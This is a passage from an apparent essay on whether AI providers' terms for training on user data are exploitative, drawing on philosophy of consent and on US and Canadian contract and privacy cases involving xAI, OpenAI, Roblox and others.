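| Ana | $50 | $100 | 67% | The provider gives her $25 |
| Ben | $1,420 | $100 | 7% | Ben gives the provider $660 |
| Chloe | $800 | $100 | 11% | Chloe gives the provider $350 |

The equal split gives backwards results: the provider seems to exploit Ana, who can easily leave, and to be too generous to Ben and Chloe, who can't. As in the hiker's case, a person's share of the surplus rises with their need, because the more they depend on the service, the more they gain from keeping it.

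The shares also depend on what we compare the deal with. Compared with having no AI service, Ben gains $4,600 in the first year, which reduces the provider's share to about 2%. Chloe judges, on reflection, that staying is $100 worse than leaving, so she has no gain to share and the provider profits from her loss.

The provider's $100 is no easier to determine. Suppose the conversations of 10 million users are worth $400 million to a provider. That is an average of $40 each, but if any one user opted out, the model would be almost exactly as good. So users get $40 if the provider pays them the average, and almost nothing if it pays them for what their own data adds. Economists have a similar problem with wages. The neoclassical theory of exploitation holds that an employer exploits workers by paying them less than the last worker adds to production. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy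 explains, this standard can mean different pay for identical work, depending on how many workers the firm already has. Paying everyone the average avoids that but ignores that Ben's code might contribute more than Ana's recipes.

Wertheimer's test doesn't require us to decide how the surplus should be divided, but we do need to know what a competitive market in training data would look like. All six services that Pandit and colleagues studied let users opt out of training and keep the service. Users who leave training on therefore get nothing extra for their data, and the providers can evidently afford to serve people who opt out. By this standard Chloe's app, which offers no opt-out, looks unfair. But existing terms are only weak evidence of what informed users would accept, since so many people never find the setting. There can also hardly be a competitive market for the one character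 Chloe wants.

Susser describes how online sellers use personal information to estimate what each customer will pay, and set prices to match. An assistant that has read years of someone's work could estimate how hard it would be for them to leave. If a provider used that estimate to offer Ben worse terms than other customers, the deal would clearly be unfair by this test, because he, like the captain who needs an anchor, would be getting a worse deal because of his need.

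### Whether a bad deal can be worse than no deal

Companies often answer complaints about their terms by saying that nobody has to use the service. Philosophers call the reasoning behind this answer the nonworseness argument. The provider of Chloe's app had no duty to offer it to her. Suppose that the app, even with its unfair terms, is better for her than nothing. If an option that is morally better than a permissible one must also be permissible, the provider may offer the unfair terms. Defenders of the argument find it strange that the provider could be allowed to ignore Chloe but not to help her a little.

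One reply is that what is better for Chloe may not be morally better, because fairness matters as well as welfare. Ferguson expects most philosophers who reject the argument to do so at this step.

Others may doubt that an option is permissible just because it is better than a permissible one. Nobody has to adopt a dog that a shelter is about to put down. But someone who adopts the dog and then keeps it hungry acts wrongly, even if a hungry life is better for the dog than death. Most philosophers who write about exploitation think the duty to deal fairly is conditional in this way. The provider may refuse to deal with Chloe, but if it does deal with her, it has to be fair.

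Ferguson (2016) pointed out that the problem also arises in reverse. Suppose unfair deals are impermissible, mutually beneficial deals are morally better than no deal, and permissible acts are always better than impermissible ones. Together, these claims imply that people are obliged to make mutually beneficial deals, which is very hard to believe. He weakened the claim that an unfair deal is no worse than none, so that concern for the victim's welfare comes before concern for fairness.

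Even if the nonworseness argument works, it does not apply to deals that leave people worse off, as Chloe's does by her own considered judgement. It also applies only when refusing to deal is permissible, and someone may be obliged to deal because of a promise or because the other person is in danger.

Whether outsiders should ban exploitative deals is another question. One worry is that a ban leaves people with nothing. *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory* (Wenner and Gray, 2026) describes Matt Zwolinski's version of this worry, that companies may respond to stricter labour rules by moving elsewhere. That is a reason to be careful with rules, but it doesn't show that the wages those companies pay are fair. Susser uses Wood's distinction between interfering with exploiters and strengthening their victims. Banning a clause interferes with exploiters, while forcing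 services to work together strengthens users by making it easier to switch.

### The power to accept an unfair deal

Susser concludes, as Joel Feinberg did, that a deal can be voluntary, benefit both sides and still be wrong. On this view, consent to an exploitative deal can be valid, but it doesn't excuse the exploitation.

Ferguson (2024) disagrees in *Exploitation's grounding problem*. He accepts that an unfair deal is wrong unless something cancels or outweighs the wrong, and that the person treated unfairly has a claim to better terms. But he argues that people can waive this claim by giving valid consent. If he is right, a provider with users' valid consent doesn't wrong them by taking too much, and exploitation wrongs people only when their consent is invalid.

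He first asks whether theories of rights allow a right to fair terms that nobody can waive. On the will theory, having a right means being able to demand or waive what it protects, so an unwaivable right to a fair deal makes no sense. On the interest theory, a right protects a person's interests whether or not the person can waive the right. For example, workers under a minimum wage law have a right to at least a certain wage and cannot waive it.

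Ferguson replies that an unfair but beneficial deal serves the worker's interests better than no deal, and that employers are usually free not to hire. If the worker's interests are too weak to require the employer to hire her, Ferguson doesn't see how they could forbid a deal that is better for her than not being hired.

This reply seems too quick because it treats the employer's offer as fixed. Ben's new terms are worth $4,600 to him in the first year, and his old ones were worth $4,800. If he had no power to accept the training clause, the provider would have to either restore the old terms or stop serving him, and losing the service would leave him with $3,180. If the chance of losing it is below about 12%, he is better off without the power to accept. So he can have an interest in being unable to accept a bad deal, even when that deal is better than none.

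Ferguson's second argument is that we already let people consent to worse things. Adults can buy cigarettes, lottery tickets and risky investments, which often leave them worse off, and their valid consent waives any complaint. They can also give things away. Ferguson considered selling a neighbour his old smartwatch for $20, though it would sell for $75 online, and then gave it to her. If he may sell the watch for $75 or give it away, he thinks he may also sell it for $20. Similarly, Ben could donate his conversations because he likes helping research, so it may seem odd that he couldn't trade them for very little.

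Someone who sells a friend a watch for $20 wants the friend to have a bargain and would refuse a higher price, while someone who accepts an unfair price would happily take more. Ferguson considers this distinction but objects that it makes the morality of a deal depend on a private attitude. Two users could willingly accept identical terms, and the provider would wrong only the one who had hoped for more. The provider usually cannot know which user that is.

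Providers do know something about why people accept their terms, though. Ferguson could have sold his watch for $75 if he had wanted to, but Chloe can't get her companion on better terms from anyone, and the company that sets the terms knows that. Ferguson would say this matters only if it makes her consent invalid, so his conclusion is only as strong as his account of what makes consent invalid.

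### Fraud, pressure and coercion

Fraud is the simplest case. Some sweatshop recruiters lie about the job, and workers who would have refused if they had known the truth have not validly consented. Ferguson calls the unfairness secondary in such cases, since the lie both invalidates the consent and lets the recruiter impose the bad terms. Similarly, if Ben's provider tells him it doesn't train on his code when it does, his acceptance doesn't give it permission to train.

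Ferguson uses "pressure" to mean high stakes or a rush to decide. A new PhD with two job offers and a few weeks to choose is under pressure but can consent validly. If one department wanted an answer on the spot, she might make a mistake she later regretted, and her consent would be doubtful. So pressure casts doubt on consent when it impairs people's thinking. A provider that shows a programmer new terms an hour before a deadline, with the choice of accepting or losing access, may be relying on that effect.

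Need doesn't have the same effect, because people in desperate situations often know exactly which of their options is best. Ben has worked out what he would lose by leaving and by accepting, and he is right to accept. Chloe's case is less certain. One of Ferguson's examples of valid consent is an academic who takes a badly paid side job to fund her photography, and he specifies that her hobby is not a compulsive, irresistible addiction. So he seems to allow that compulsion could make a difference. Chloe values the app at half of what her behaviour suggests, which may be the kind of mistake he has in mind, though most habits are far from irresistible.

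Ferguson thinks coercion explains most of the remaining cases of wrongful exploitation. He uses a moral baseline, so a threat coerces only if carrying it out would be wrong. The traveller in the desert presumably has a duty to save the hiker, so "pay $1,000 or I leave" is a coercive threat and the hiker's consent is invalid. Extreme poverty might be similar. If it is wrong to leave people to pick rags, an employer who threatens to do so unless they accept a sweatshop wage coerces them too.

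Most people who offer unfair deals have no duty to deal, however, so they may threaten to walk away. Expanding the duty would create another problem. In Vrousalis's pit case, leaving B to die is worse than charging an exploitative price for the rescue. So if every provider were obliged to serve people like Chloe, a company that refused to make companion apps would act worse than one that made them on exploitative terms. Ferguson concludes that many standard examples of exploitation involve valid consent and don't wrong anyone.

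Ferguson thinks unfairness alone does not invalidate consent, because a bad price doesn't interfere with a person's decision the way lies and threats do. The academic photographer, for example, understands that her side job pays too little and takes it anyway. But an unfair price can be evidence that something else is wrong with the consent. Ferguson notes that when someone is enthusiastic about an apparently harmful deal, we suspect that they have been misled or don't understand it. If Chloe would give up $1,200 worth of privacy for $900 worth of company, that is a good reason to look at how the app obtained her agreement.

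On a welfare-based account, bad terms can leave the provider without permission even if nobody lied to or threatened the user. Ferguson's argument doesn't refute this, because he assumes that consent is what gives permission. A critic who agrees with him should look for a defect in how Chloe came to accept, but Wolmarans and Voorhoeve's account lets a critic object to the missing opt-out itself.

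Whether an unfair deal makes consent invalid affects what the provider may do with the data. If Chloe's consent is invalid, the provider has no permission to train on her conversations. If her consent is valid but the deal is unfair, as Susser would allow, the provider has permission but owes her better terms. On Ferguson's view, if her consent is valid, she has no complaint about the unfairness.

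### Other people, and consent that is partly valid

Ferguson's conclusion covers only wrongs that one party to a deal does to the other. His argument resembles Robert Nozick's defence of a basketball star who grows rich because fans willingly pay to watch him. Nozick's critics answer that great wealth gives the star power over people who never bought a ticket. Ferguson accepts that a deal's effects on outsiders may make it wrong, but that is a different objection from saying the star exploits his fans.

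Ferguson also considers whether consent can be valid to a degree. Suppose A threatens to flick B's ear unless she hands over a bite of her sandwich, and she does. A has no right to flick her ear, but the threat is so slight that her consent may be partly valid. A more serious threat would make it less valid. Ferguson finds it hard to accept that an act could be permissible to a degree. He prefers a threshold above which consent gives full permission, but he doesn't say where it lies.

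Refusing the new terms would leave Ben $1,420 worse off than accepting them, which is much worse than having his ear flicked and much milder than being shot. If his provider promised him the old terms, anyone who holds a threshold view has to decide whether a loss of that size is enough to invalidate his consent. If it made no such promise, its threat to stop serving him is permissible, and on Ferguson's account the size of the loss makes no difference.

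## How American courts test agreement and unconscionability in online terms

In a dispute over online terms, an American judge usually decides whether the user agreed to the terms before considering whether that consent was free. If the user did agree, they can still argue that the terms are unconscionable, meaning so unfairly made and so unfair in content that a court should refuse to enforce them. Dependence can weaken the user's case on agreement but strengthen their case on unconscionability.

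### What counts as agreeing online

Courts classify online terms by what the user has to do. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, lists the four types that California courts recognise. With scrollwrap, users must scroll through all the terms before they can click "I agree". With clickwrap, they click "I agree" or tick a box beside a link to the terms, which they don't have to open. With a sign-in wrap, a notice tells them that signing up or buying counts as agreement. With browsewrap, the terms sit behind a link, often in the footer, and are meant to bind everyone who uses the site.

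Courts usually enforce scrollwrap and clickwrap and rarely enforce browsewrap, so most litigation is about sign-in wraps. If the company can't show that the user actually knew about the terms, it has to pass a two-part test, which a federal judge restated in *Dawson v. Target Corporation* (2025). The website must have given "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the terms, and the user must have done something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously showed agreement.

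Courts can enforce online terms against people who never read them. In Feds for Freedom v. Meta, the plaintiff said it had never read Instagram's terms, but the court upheld them because a clear notice with a link was enough, according to *Court Upholds Instagram's TOS* on law professor Eric Goldman's blog. Miller and Wertheimer similarly argue that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, but the courts ask only whether people could have found the terms, not whether an ordinary reader could have understood them.

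### How Grok's terms failed to bind a user

Austin Skaggs created an account with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in September 2025. In May 2026 he sued, alleging that xAI had disclosed users' private queries to third parties. xAI asked the court in California to move the case to Texas, because its terms required users to sue there. In Skaggs v. X.AI, decided on 13 August 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused, holding that Skaggs had never agreed to the terms.

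xAI relied on two screens, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes in detail. The sign-up page had a black background and four buttons, for signing up through X, email, Apple or Google. Under the last button was the line "Already have an account? Sign in." Then came empty space and, at the very bottom, a notice in grey with white links. The judge reasoned that new users would choose a button, see a line meant for people who already had accounts, and read no further. White links barely stood out from light grey text, and the page's heading was white too, so the colour didn't tell anyone where to click.

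A notice on the chat page read "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy". It was at the bottom of the page, although xAI told the court that it was directly beneath the box where users type. The box was in the top third of the page, with nothing between it and the notice to draw the eye down. The links weren't underlined.

### Reliance as a reason to expect terms

Courts that follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also consider the context of the transaction. Someone who buys a single pair of socks has less reason to expect a contract than someone who opens a bank account.

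xAI won on this point. Skaggs made an account although Grok doesn't require one. According to his complaint, he then used Grok throughout 2025 and 2026 to ask about his finances, investments, health and business projects. The judge thought that such a user should expect "some sort of continuing relationship" with terms attached, and that the sensitivity of the queries was another reason to expect terms. Goldman goes further in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* and thinks people who choose to use Grok extensively do so at their own risk.

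The judge's reasoning is partly persuasive, since people who open a lasting account and type in details of their health should expect some rules about those details. But much of the use she relied on came after Skaggs signed up, so it can't show what he should have expected when he did. That later use fits better with xAI's other argument, that he agreed again with every message he sent. Expecting some terms also doesn't mean expecting these ones, since a person who confides in a chatbot may well assume that the terms keep the conversation private.

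The judge's reasoning also doesn't distinguish between people who use a service heavily because they enjoy it and people who do so because they need it. Chloe talks to her companion app most evenings about her family and her health, so her provider would easily win on context. Dev's provider would have a harder time, because his university requires him to have an account and the judge gave weight to Skaggs having a choice.

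Context counted against Skaggs, who saw a poor notice, but it can also help a buyer. Proskauer's *Why a Transaction's Context Matters* (2025) describes a buyer who clicked "Place Order" just above an underlined blue link to the terms. The court found the design adequate but held that the buyer wasn't bound, because of the context of the purchase.

Skaggs won anyway, because having reason to expect terms doesn't make up for a notice that people are unlikely to see. Reliance will matter most when the notice's design is borderline.

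### Tejon and Dahdah

The law firm Proskauer compares two 2026 appeals court decisions that reached opposite results. In Tejon v. Zeus Networks, a subscriber to a video service sued over privacy, and the company wanted to send the case to arbitration. The subscription page linked to the terms in small grey text below two large red buttons, among details about age limits and automatic renewal. A divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit held that the subscriber wasn't bound by the terms.

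In Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, a man sued over marketing calls he received after using a website that refers people to mortgage lenders. He had clicked "Calculate" and then "Calculate your FREE results", and directly below each button was a notice with a blue link. The Sixth Circuit held that he was bound by the terms on two of his three visits. The court called the question close and was concerned about the small print, but it was persuaded in part because people looking for a mortgage expect a continuing relationship.

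In Garcia v. Roblox, a federal court in California took a similar view of the children's gaming platform, according to National Law Review's *ARBITRATION UNLOCKED* (2026). The court thought that downloading an app and using it repeatedly showed an ongoing relationship, and that the plaintiffs' purchases and long use made the relationship clearer.

| Case | What the user saw | Bound? |
|---|---|---|
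| Skaggs, sign-up page | Grey notice at the bottom, below a line for existing users | No |
| Skaggs, chat page | Notice far below the query box, links not underlined | No |
| Tejon | Small grey text under large red buttons | No |
| Dahdah | Blue link directly below the button, on two screens | Yes, for two visits |
| Garcia | Linked notice directly below "Sign Up", mentioning arbitration | Yes |

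These results are fairly consistent once we compare the screens users saw, though Proskauer notes that the courts also applied different states' laws. Goldman told KQED that the details of the interface "matter a ton". In Hoover v. Cleo AI, another 2026 case, one company's terms bound some plaintiffs but not another because they had seen different screens. xAI and its affiliates had also won five earlier cases, and in two of them the plaintiffs admitted having seen the terms.

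A provider that loses on these grounds can fix the problem easily. Rob Freund, a lawyer whose analysis PPC Land reports, points out that if xAI had required users to tick a box, the court wouldn't have needed to study colours and spacing. A tick box makes users more likely to notice the terms, but it doesn't make refusing them any easier. Ben would tick it, since leaving would cost him $1,620. So this part of the law protects users who didn't notice the terms, but does very little for those who noticed them and feel they can't refuse.

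Ben might not want a court to find that he never agreed to any terms, because his strongest complaint is that his provider promised in its old terms not to train on his code. If the court does find that, he may lose the right to enforce the promise as part of the contract, though he might still have a claim for false advertising.

### Children and their parents

Minors can disown ("disaffirm") most contracts they make without showing that the terms were hidden or unfair. The girl in Garcia tried to use this right to avoid arbitration. She and the other plaintiffs alleged that Roblox had secretly recorded children's online interactions and details of their devices.

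The court held that she hadn't effectively disowned the contract, at least until she stopped playing in September 2025, because she kept using Roblox after the lawsuit began. A minor can't keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its obligations. The court also thought it fair to bind her because her parents, who were clearly bound themselves, had created and supervised the accounts.

The rule against keeping the benefits of a rejected contract makes sense for a child who returns a bicycle and wants the money back. It is harsher for a child who is attached to a service. A fifteen-year-old in Chloe's position would have to give up her companion before she could reject the terms, so the minors with the most reason to want this protection may be the least able to use it.

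But parents aren't always bound by what their children do. In the *Order Denying Defendant Roblox Corporation's Renewed Motion to Compel* (2025), another federal court in California considered the case of Damien Uhl, who had let his daughter open a Roblox account with his email address. The account was used to buy Robux, the platform's currency, more than 160 times. Roblox argued that Uhl agreed to arbitration with each purchase, either by making it himself or by authorising his daughter to make it. The court found that Roblox had proved neither, so it refused to order arbitration.

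### Unconscionability

A user who agreed to the terms can still argue that they are unconscionable. The classic case is Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided in 1965. Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods in instalments from the same shop since 1957. Under her contracts, the shop spread each payment over everything she had bought, so she fully owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. If she owed $100 on a bed and $300 on a stereo, for example, a $40 payment would reduce the debt on the bed by only $10.

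In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), Ora Lee Williams had bought a stereo for about $515 in 1962 and soon missed her payments. The shop relied on a clause in its contracts to try to take back everything she had bought since 1957. It knew that she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that unconscionability generally involves an "absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other, and that a gross inequality of bargaining power can make a choice meaningless. The court sent the case back to the trial court to find out how the shop had obtained her agreement, without deciding whether the clause was unconscionable.

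Lawyers now call the first element procedural unconscionability and the second substantive. This closely resembles Susser's division between procedural and substantive unfairness, except that fine print and pressure can count as procedural faults even if nobody deceived or manipulated the user. Many states require some of each, and California's Supreme Court applied a sliding scale in Armendariz v. Foundation Health (2000), under which the worse the terms are, the less the user has to prove about how the company got agreement, and vice versa.

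In a February 2026 case about a contract that was very hard to read, the same court held by six votes to one that tiny or badly placed print doesn't by itself make an agreement unconscionable. It also held that courts must look closely at the terms of such contracts for unfairness (Konnath, 2026, *Calif. Justices Revive 'Unreadable' Arbitration Agreement Suit*). This fits the sliding scale, under which a user who shows that a contract was unreadable must still show that something in it was unfair.

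### H&R Block and Roblox

The tax firm H&R Block lost on both elements in Rios v. HRB Digital in October 2025, according to a summary of the ruling by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Customers alleged that H&R Block had passed their confidential tax data to third parties through tracking code on its website. They accepted having agreed to its terms through a clickwrap, but objected to the arbitration clause.

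On procedure, the court noted that H&R Block presented this standard contract during tax season, when customers had little practical ability to reject it. Customers could opt out of arbitration within 30 days, but the court thought this didn't fix the problem, because the option was buried in a long document and they had to opt out again every year. On substance, the clause limited how many claims could go ahead at once and made the rest wait, possibly for years. The court struck down the whole arbitration agreement because it thought the unfairness affected all of it.

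In Garcia, Roblox won on both elements of unconscionability. The court accepted that Roblox's terms were a contract of adhesion, a standard form that customers must take or leave, and that any such contract involves some procedural unconscionability. But the notice was clear, and the plaintiffs didn't identify any particular one-sided term.

Almost every AI provider's contract is a contract of adhesion, so Ben and Chloe start in roughly the same position as Roblox's customers did. H&R Block's customers also faced bad timing, a hidden opt-out and a clause that could block their claims. A user could cite the court's view of that opt-out to challenge a training clause with a hidden setting, but only by analogy, since the case was about arbitration.

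### When there is no alternative

Bragg v. Linden Research (2007) relates most directly to dependence. Linden ran the virtual world Second Life, where users could own virtual land. It accused Marc Bragg, a lawyer in Pennsylvania, of buying land through a loophole, and froze his account. He sued, and Linden asked for arbitration under its terms.

A federal court in Pennsylvania, applying California law, refused to enforce the arbitration clause. The terms were take-it-or-leave-it, and Linden had put the clause under a heading for general provisions. Bragg's experience as a lawyer didn't help Linden, because he never had a chance to negotiate. The court also accepted that Second Life was the only virtual world that gave its users property rights in land, which undercut the common defense that customers could have gone elsewhere.

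The terms were also one-sided. Linden could close accounts and change the contract at will, while users who wanted to bring a claim had to pay for expensive arbitration in San Francisco.

Chloe could make a similar argument, because no other company offers her companion. But every product is unique in some respect, and a court could reply that there are plenty of other companion apps. Ben's argument is weaker, since a rival would give him 85% of the value. Bragg's lack of alternatives wouldn't have helped him if Linden's terms had been fair.

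Courts judge unconscionability as of the time the parties made the contract. Chloe wasn't attached to her app when she installed it and could have refused the terms without losing anything, so her provider could argue that her dependence came too late to matter. Ben's position is better on this point because he accepted new terms after he had come to rely on the service, and a court could treat that as a new contract.

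### A Canadian test that mentions dependence

Canada's Supreme Court looked at inequality of bargaining power more directly in Uber v. Heller (2020). David Heller delivered food for Uber in Ontario and earned $400 to $600 a week. He brought a class action claiming that drivers like him were employees. Uber's contract required him to take disputes to mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands. The fees would have been US$14,500, close to his yearly income, and he would also have had to pay for a lawyer and travel.

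The majority held that a contract is unconscionable if unequal bargaining power leads to an improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly benefits the stronger party or harms the weaker one. Bargaining power is unequal when one party can't adequately protect its interests while making the contract. The judges gave two common examples: the weaker party depends so much on the stronger that refusing would have serious consequences, or only one side understands the terms. The stronger party doesn't have to know about the other's weakness or mean to take advantage of it.

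Heller won mainly because of the second kind of inequality. He couldn't negotiate the contract, he knew much less than Uber, and the contract didn't mention what arbitration would cost. So the court recognised dependence as a ground without having to decide how much dependence is enough.

This test would help Dev, because failing his course is a serious consequence. It would also help Chloe, who would not have to prove that her provider knew how attached she was. Both would still have to show that the bargain was improvident, and a clause that allows training on ordinary essays may not be. Justice Brown, who agreed that Heller should win but for other reasons, thought the majority had expanded the doctrine drastically while giving little guidance on how to apply it. His worry is partly justified, because hardly any consumer can negotiate a standard contract, so the first condition excludes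 very few of these contracts.

### Whether refusing to enforce is paternalistic

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that a judge can refuse to enforce an exploitative contract without being paternalistic. Her argument answers the common objection that judges shouldn't rescue adults from their own bargains. On her account, people act paternalistically when they put their own judgement in place of someone else's, on matters that are that person's to decide, because they think they would judge better. A judge may instead accept that Williams knew what she was doing and still be unwilling to help the shop take her furniture. The court is then declining to take part in something wrong, much as a person might decline to help a friend collect an unfair debt.

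Shiffrin's argument shows that judges can have a respectable motive for applying the doctrine, but they may have other motives too. Wright's opinion mentions how little education a buyer may have, which seems to reflect, at least partly, a wish to protect people who can't protect themselves.

A court's refusal to enforce a clause may also affect buyers in the same way whether the judge doubts their competence or has scruples about enforcing it. In a 1975 article, the legal scholar Richard Epstein defended the clause in Williams on the ground that used furniture loses value quickly, so a shop needs extra security before it will lend to poor customers. If courts refuse to enforce such clauses, customers who wanted the deal may be left with nothing.

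Shiffrin can reply that the parties are still free to make the deal and carry it out. They lose only the state's help if one of them backs out, and nobody is entitled to that help for every bargain. I think this is right about the shop, which needed a court order to get the furniture back. It fits training use less well, because a provider already has Chloe's conversations and doesn't need a judge's help to train on them. The clause comes before a court only if she sues and the provider relies on it as a defence. Shiffrin's argument would then apply again, because a judge who dismissed her case on the basis of a clause that may be exploitative would be helping the provider.

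Users can sometimes sue over the clause itself. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act bars companies from putting an unconscionable provision in a consumer contract. But it protects people who buy or lease goods or services for personal use, so it seems to leave out Ben, who uses his assistant for work, and anyone who uses a service for free.

### Economic duress and undue influence

Two older doctrines come closer to the philosophical idea of coercion. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, people can cancel a contract for duress if an improper threat led them to agree and left them no reasonable alternative. Wertheimer's two conditions for coercion are nearly the same, and he drew on the law in developing them.

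Economic duress is duress by financial threat. In Austin Instrument v. Loral (1971), Loral had a contract to supply the US Navy with radar sets and bought parts from Austin. Austin stopped deliveries until Loral agreed to pay more and give it further work. Loral asked ten other manufacturers for the parts, but none could deliver in time, so it gave in. New York's highest court held that this was duress and that Loral could recover the extra money.

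Austin had threatened to break a contract, so, as under the moral test, Ben would have a much better case if his provider threatened to cut him off during a year he had already paid for than if it declined to renew. He would still have to show that the rival service wasn't a reasonable alternative, and the provider would point out that he could switch and sue for his losses.

Undue influence is unfair persuasion by someone who dominates the victim, or whom the victim can reasonably trust to look after their welfare. It doesn't require a threat. In Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District (1966), police had just arrested a California teacher for homosexual activity, and he hadn't slept for about 40 hours. The superintendent and the principal came to his flat and pressed him to resign at once. The court rejected his claim of duress because the school officials had the right to dismiss him, but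 it allowed his claim of undue influence to proceed. It listed warning signs such as an unusual time or place, a demand to finish the business immediately, and statements that there is no time to consult a lawyer.

This doctrine fits Chloe's case better than duress does. Suppose her companion told her late one evening that it would miss her terribly if she didn't accept the new terms. The company would have used a relationship of trust to get her agreement, without making an improper threat. The claim would be novel, and a court would have to treat the character's words as the company's. If Chloe clicked "accept" on an ordinary screen, her attachment to the app wouldn't be enough, because the doctrine requires unfair persuasion as well as a vulnerable person.

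State governments are already making a related complaint under other laws. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. They also cite the flattery and imitation of human emotion in some of its models as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent.

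### From arbitration clauses to data

Most of these rulings decide where or how a dispute will be heard. Skaggs was about moving a case to Texas, and Tejon, Dahdah, Garcia, Rios, Bragg and Heller were about arbitration. None of them decided whether a user had validly consented to a company's use of their data.

Companies raise these clauses first because so much money depends on them. Frankfurt Kurnit, writing about a May 2026 class action over ChatGPT queries, notes that California's wiretap law allows $5,000 per violation and that the plaintiff expects millions of class members. If a court enforces the arbitration clause, each user has to bring a small claim in private arbitration. Federal law also favours arbitration. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the US Supreme Court overrode a California rule that treated many contract terms banning consumer class actions as unconscionable.

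A few courts have decided whether users agreed to the use of their data. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Meta secretly captured Facebook users' voiceprints, finding that the plaintiff had agreed to let Meta use his personal data when he signed up. Signing up also committed him to terms about where he could sue.

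Consent is likely to come up often, because people are bringing wiretap claims against many AI products. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) mentions voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants. Federal wiretap law generally allows an interception if one party to the conversation consents, while California's requires everyone's consent.

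### OpenAI's consent defence

In May 2026 Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that tracking code on its website passed her queries about her health, finances and other private matters to Meta and Google. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on federal and California wiretap law and on California's constitutional right to privacy.

MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in July to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture had consented by accepting its privacy policy. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026), OpenAI says she accepted the policy when she created her account and entered prompts, and the policy told users that prompts go to vendors and service providers.

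Judge Marilyn Huff never ruled on that motion because Couture amended her complaint first. The new version quotes OpenAI's marketing, including a report that described ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally" consulted by 40 million people a day (Drecksler 2026, *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*). Couture says the company encourages people to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise save for a doctor or a close friend.

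OpenAI filed a second motion on 19 August. It argued that its terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (quoted in MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). It also argued that Couture consented because she uses Facebook and Google, whose policies disclose those companies' data practices (MLex, *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping*, 2026). Huff tentatively set a hearing for 2 November, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December 2026.

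Skaggs may help Couture because ChatGPT's home page carried a notice much like Grok's, telling people that by messaging the chatbot they agree to the terms. Frankfurt Kurnit doubts that ChatGPT's notice would bind anyone, because a user could send a message without seeing it. But "Terms" was underlined on ChatGPT's page, and Couture also created an account, so the outcome may depend largely on what the sign-up page looked like.

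Even a clear notice has to cover the practice in dispute. In Calhoun v. Google (2024), people who used Chrome without syncing it to their Google accounts said that Google had collected their data anyway. The Ninth Circuit held that the question was whether a reasonable user who read Google's disclosures would think they were consenting to that collection. Couture could argue that people who read about "vendors and service providers" think of the companies that host ChatGPT, not Meta. OpenAI answers that its policy makes no exception for any subject, including health.

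So far the parties seem to be arguing about what OpenAI told Couture, and hardly about whether she could have refused. Her claim that OpenAI invites people to share intimate details could support an argument about dependence, but she seems to be using it to show that people expected privacy. A court could accept that ChatGPT was the only place she felt able to talk about her health and still dismiss the case because the policy was clear.

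Two other suits challenge how OpenAI uses people's conversations. In one, two ChatGPT users allege that the company let "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In the other, filed in October 2026 on behalf of children, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users "without valid consent" and trained its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. If the second suit survives the early motions, a court may have to decide whether accepting a chatbot's terms gives the provider permission to train on what a child types.

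## Changes to the terms after users have come to depend on the service

When a service changes its terms after someone has used it for two years, that person may have to accept them or lose a tool or companion they have come to rely on. Someone signing up for the first time can usually refuse the terms without losing anything they already have.

A programmer with Ben's needs who is choosing a service today would gain $720 a year by picking his provider over the rival, so she will put up with a bad clause only if it costs her less than that. Ben will put up with one that costs him up to $1,620 in the first year, because he would also lose $900 by switching, and that $900 is the extra amount the provider can take from him.

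Existing users have some protection when everyone gets the same terms. If Ben's provider adds a clause that costs each user $1,000 a year, Ben will stay, but new customers will choose the rival, so a company that wants to grow has a strong reason not to add the clause. This protection weakens as growth slows. It also fails when a change affects only existing users, such as a decision to train on old conversations, because new customers have none.

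Chloe accepted her app's terms before she became attached to the app. A later change to the terms would be the first time her attachment could influence what she agrees to.

Under Ben's three baselines, a change may be a threat or an offer depending on what the provider had promised. Anthropic in 2025 and Twitch in 2026 took very different approaches to changes that let them train AI on what existing users produced.

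### Claude's consumer plans in 2025

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless the user opted out. The change did not apply to its business, government and education services. Anthropic had previously trained on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Heise's *Opt-out required* notes that the earlier policy had set the company apart from its competitors.

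| | Before | Accept, with the training switch on | Accept, with the switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training use | Only if the user had opted in | New and resumed chats | No, with exceptions for flagged chats and feedback |
| Retention | 30 days | Five years | 30 days, but five years for feedback |

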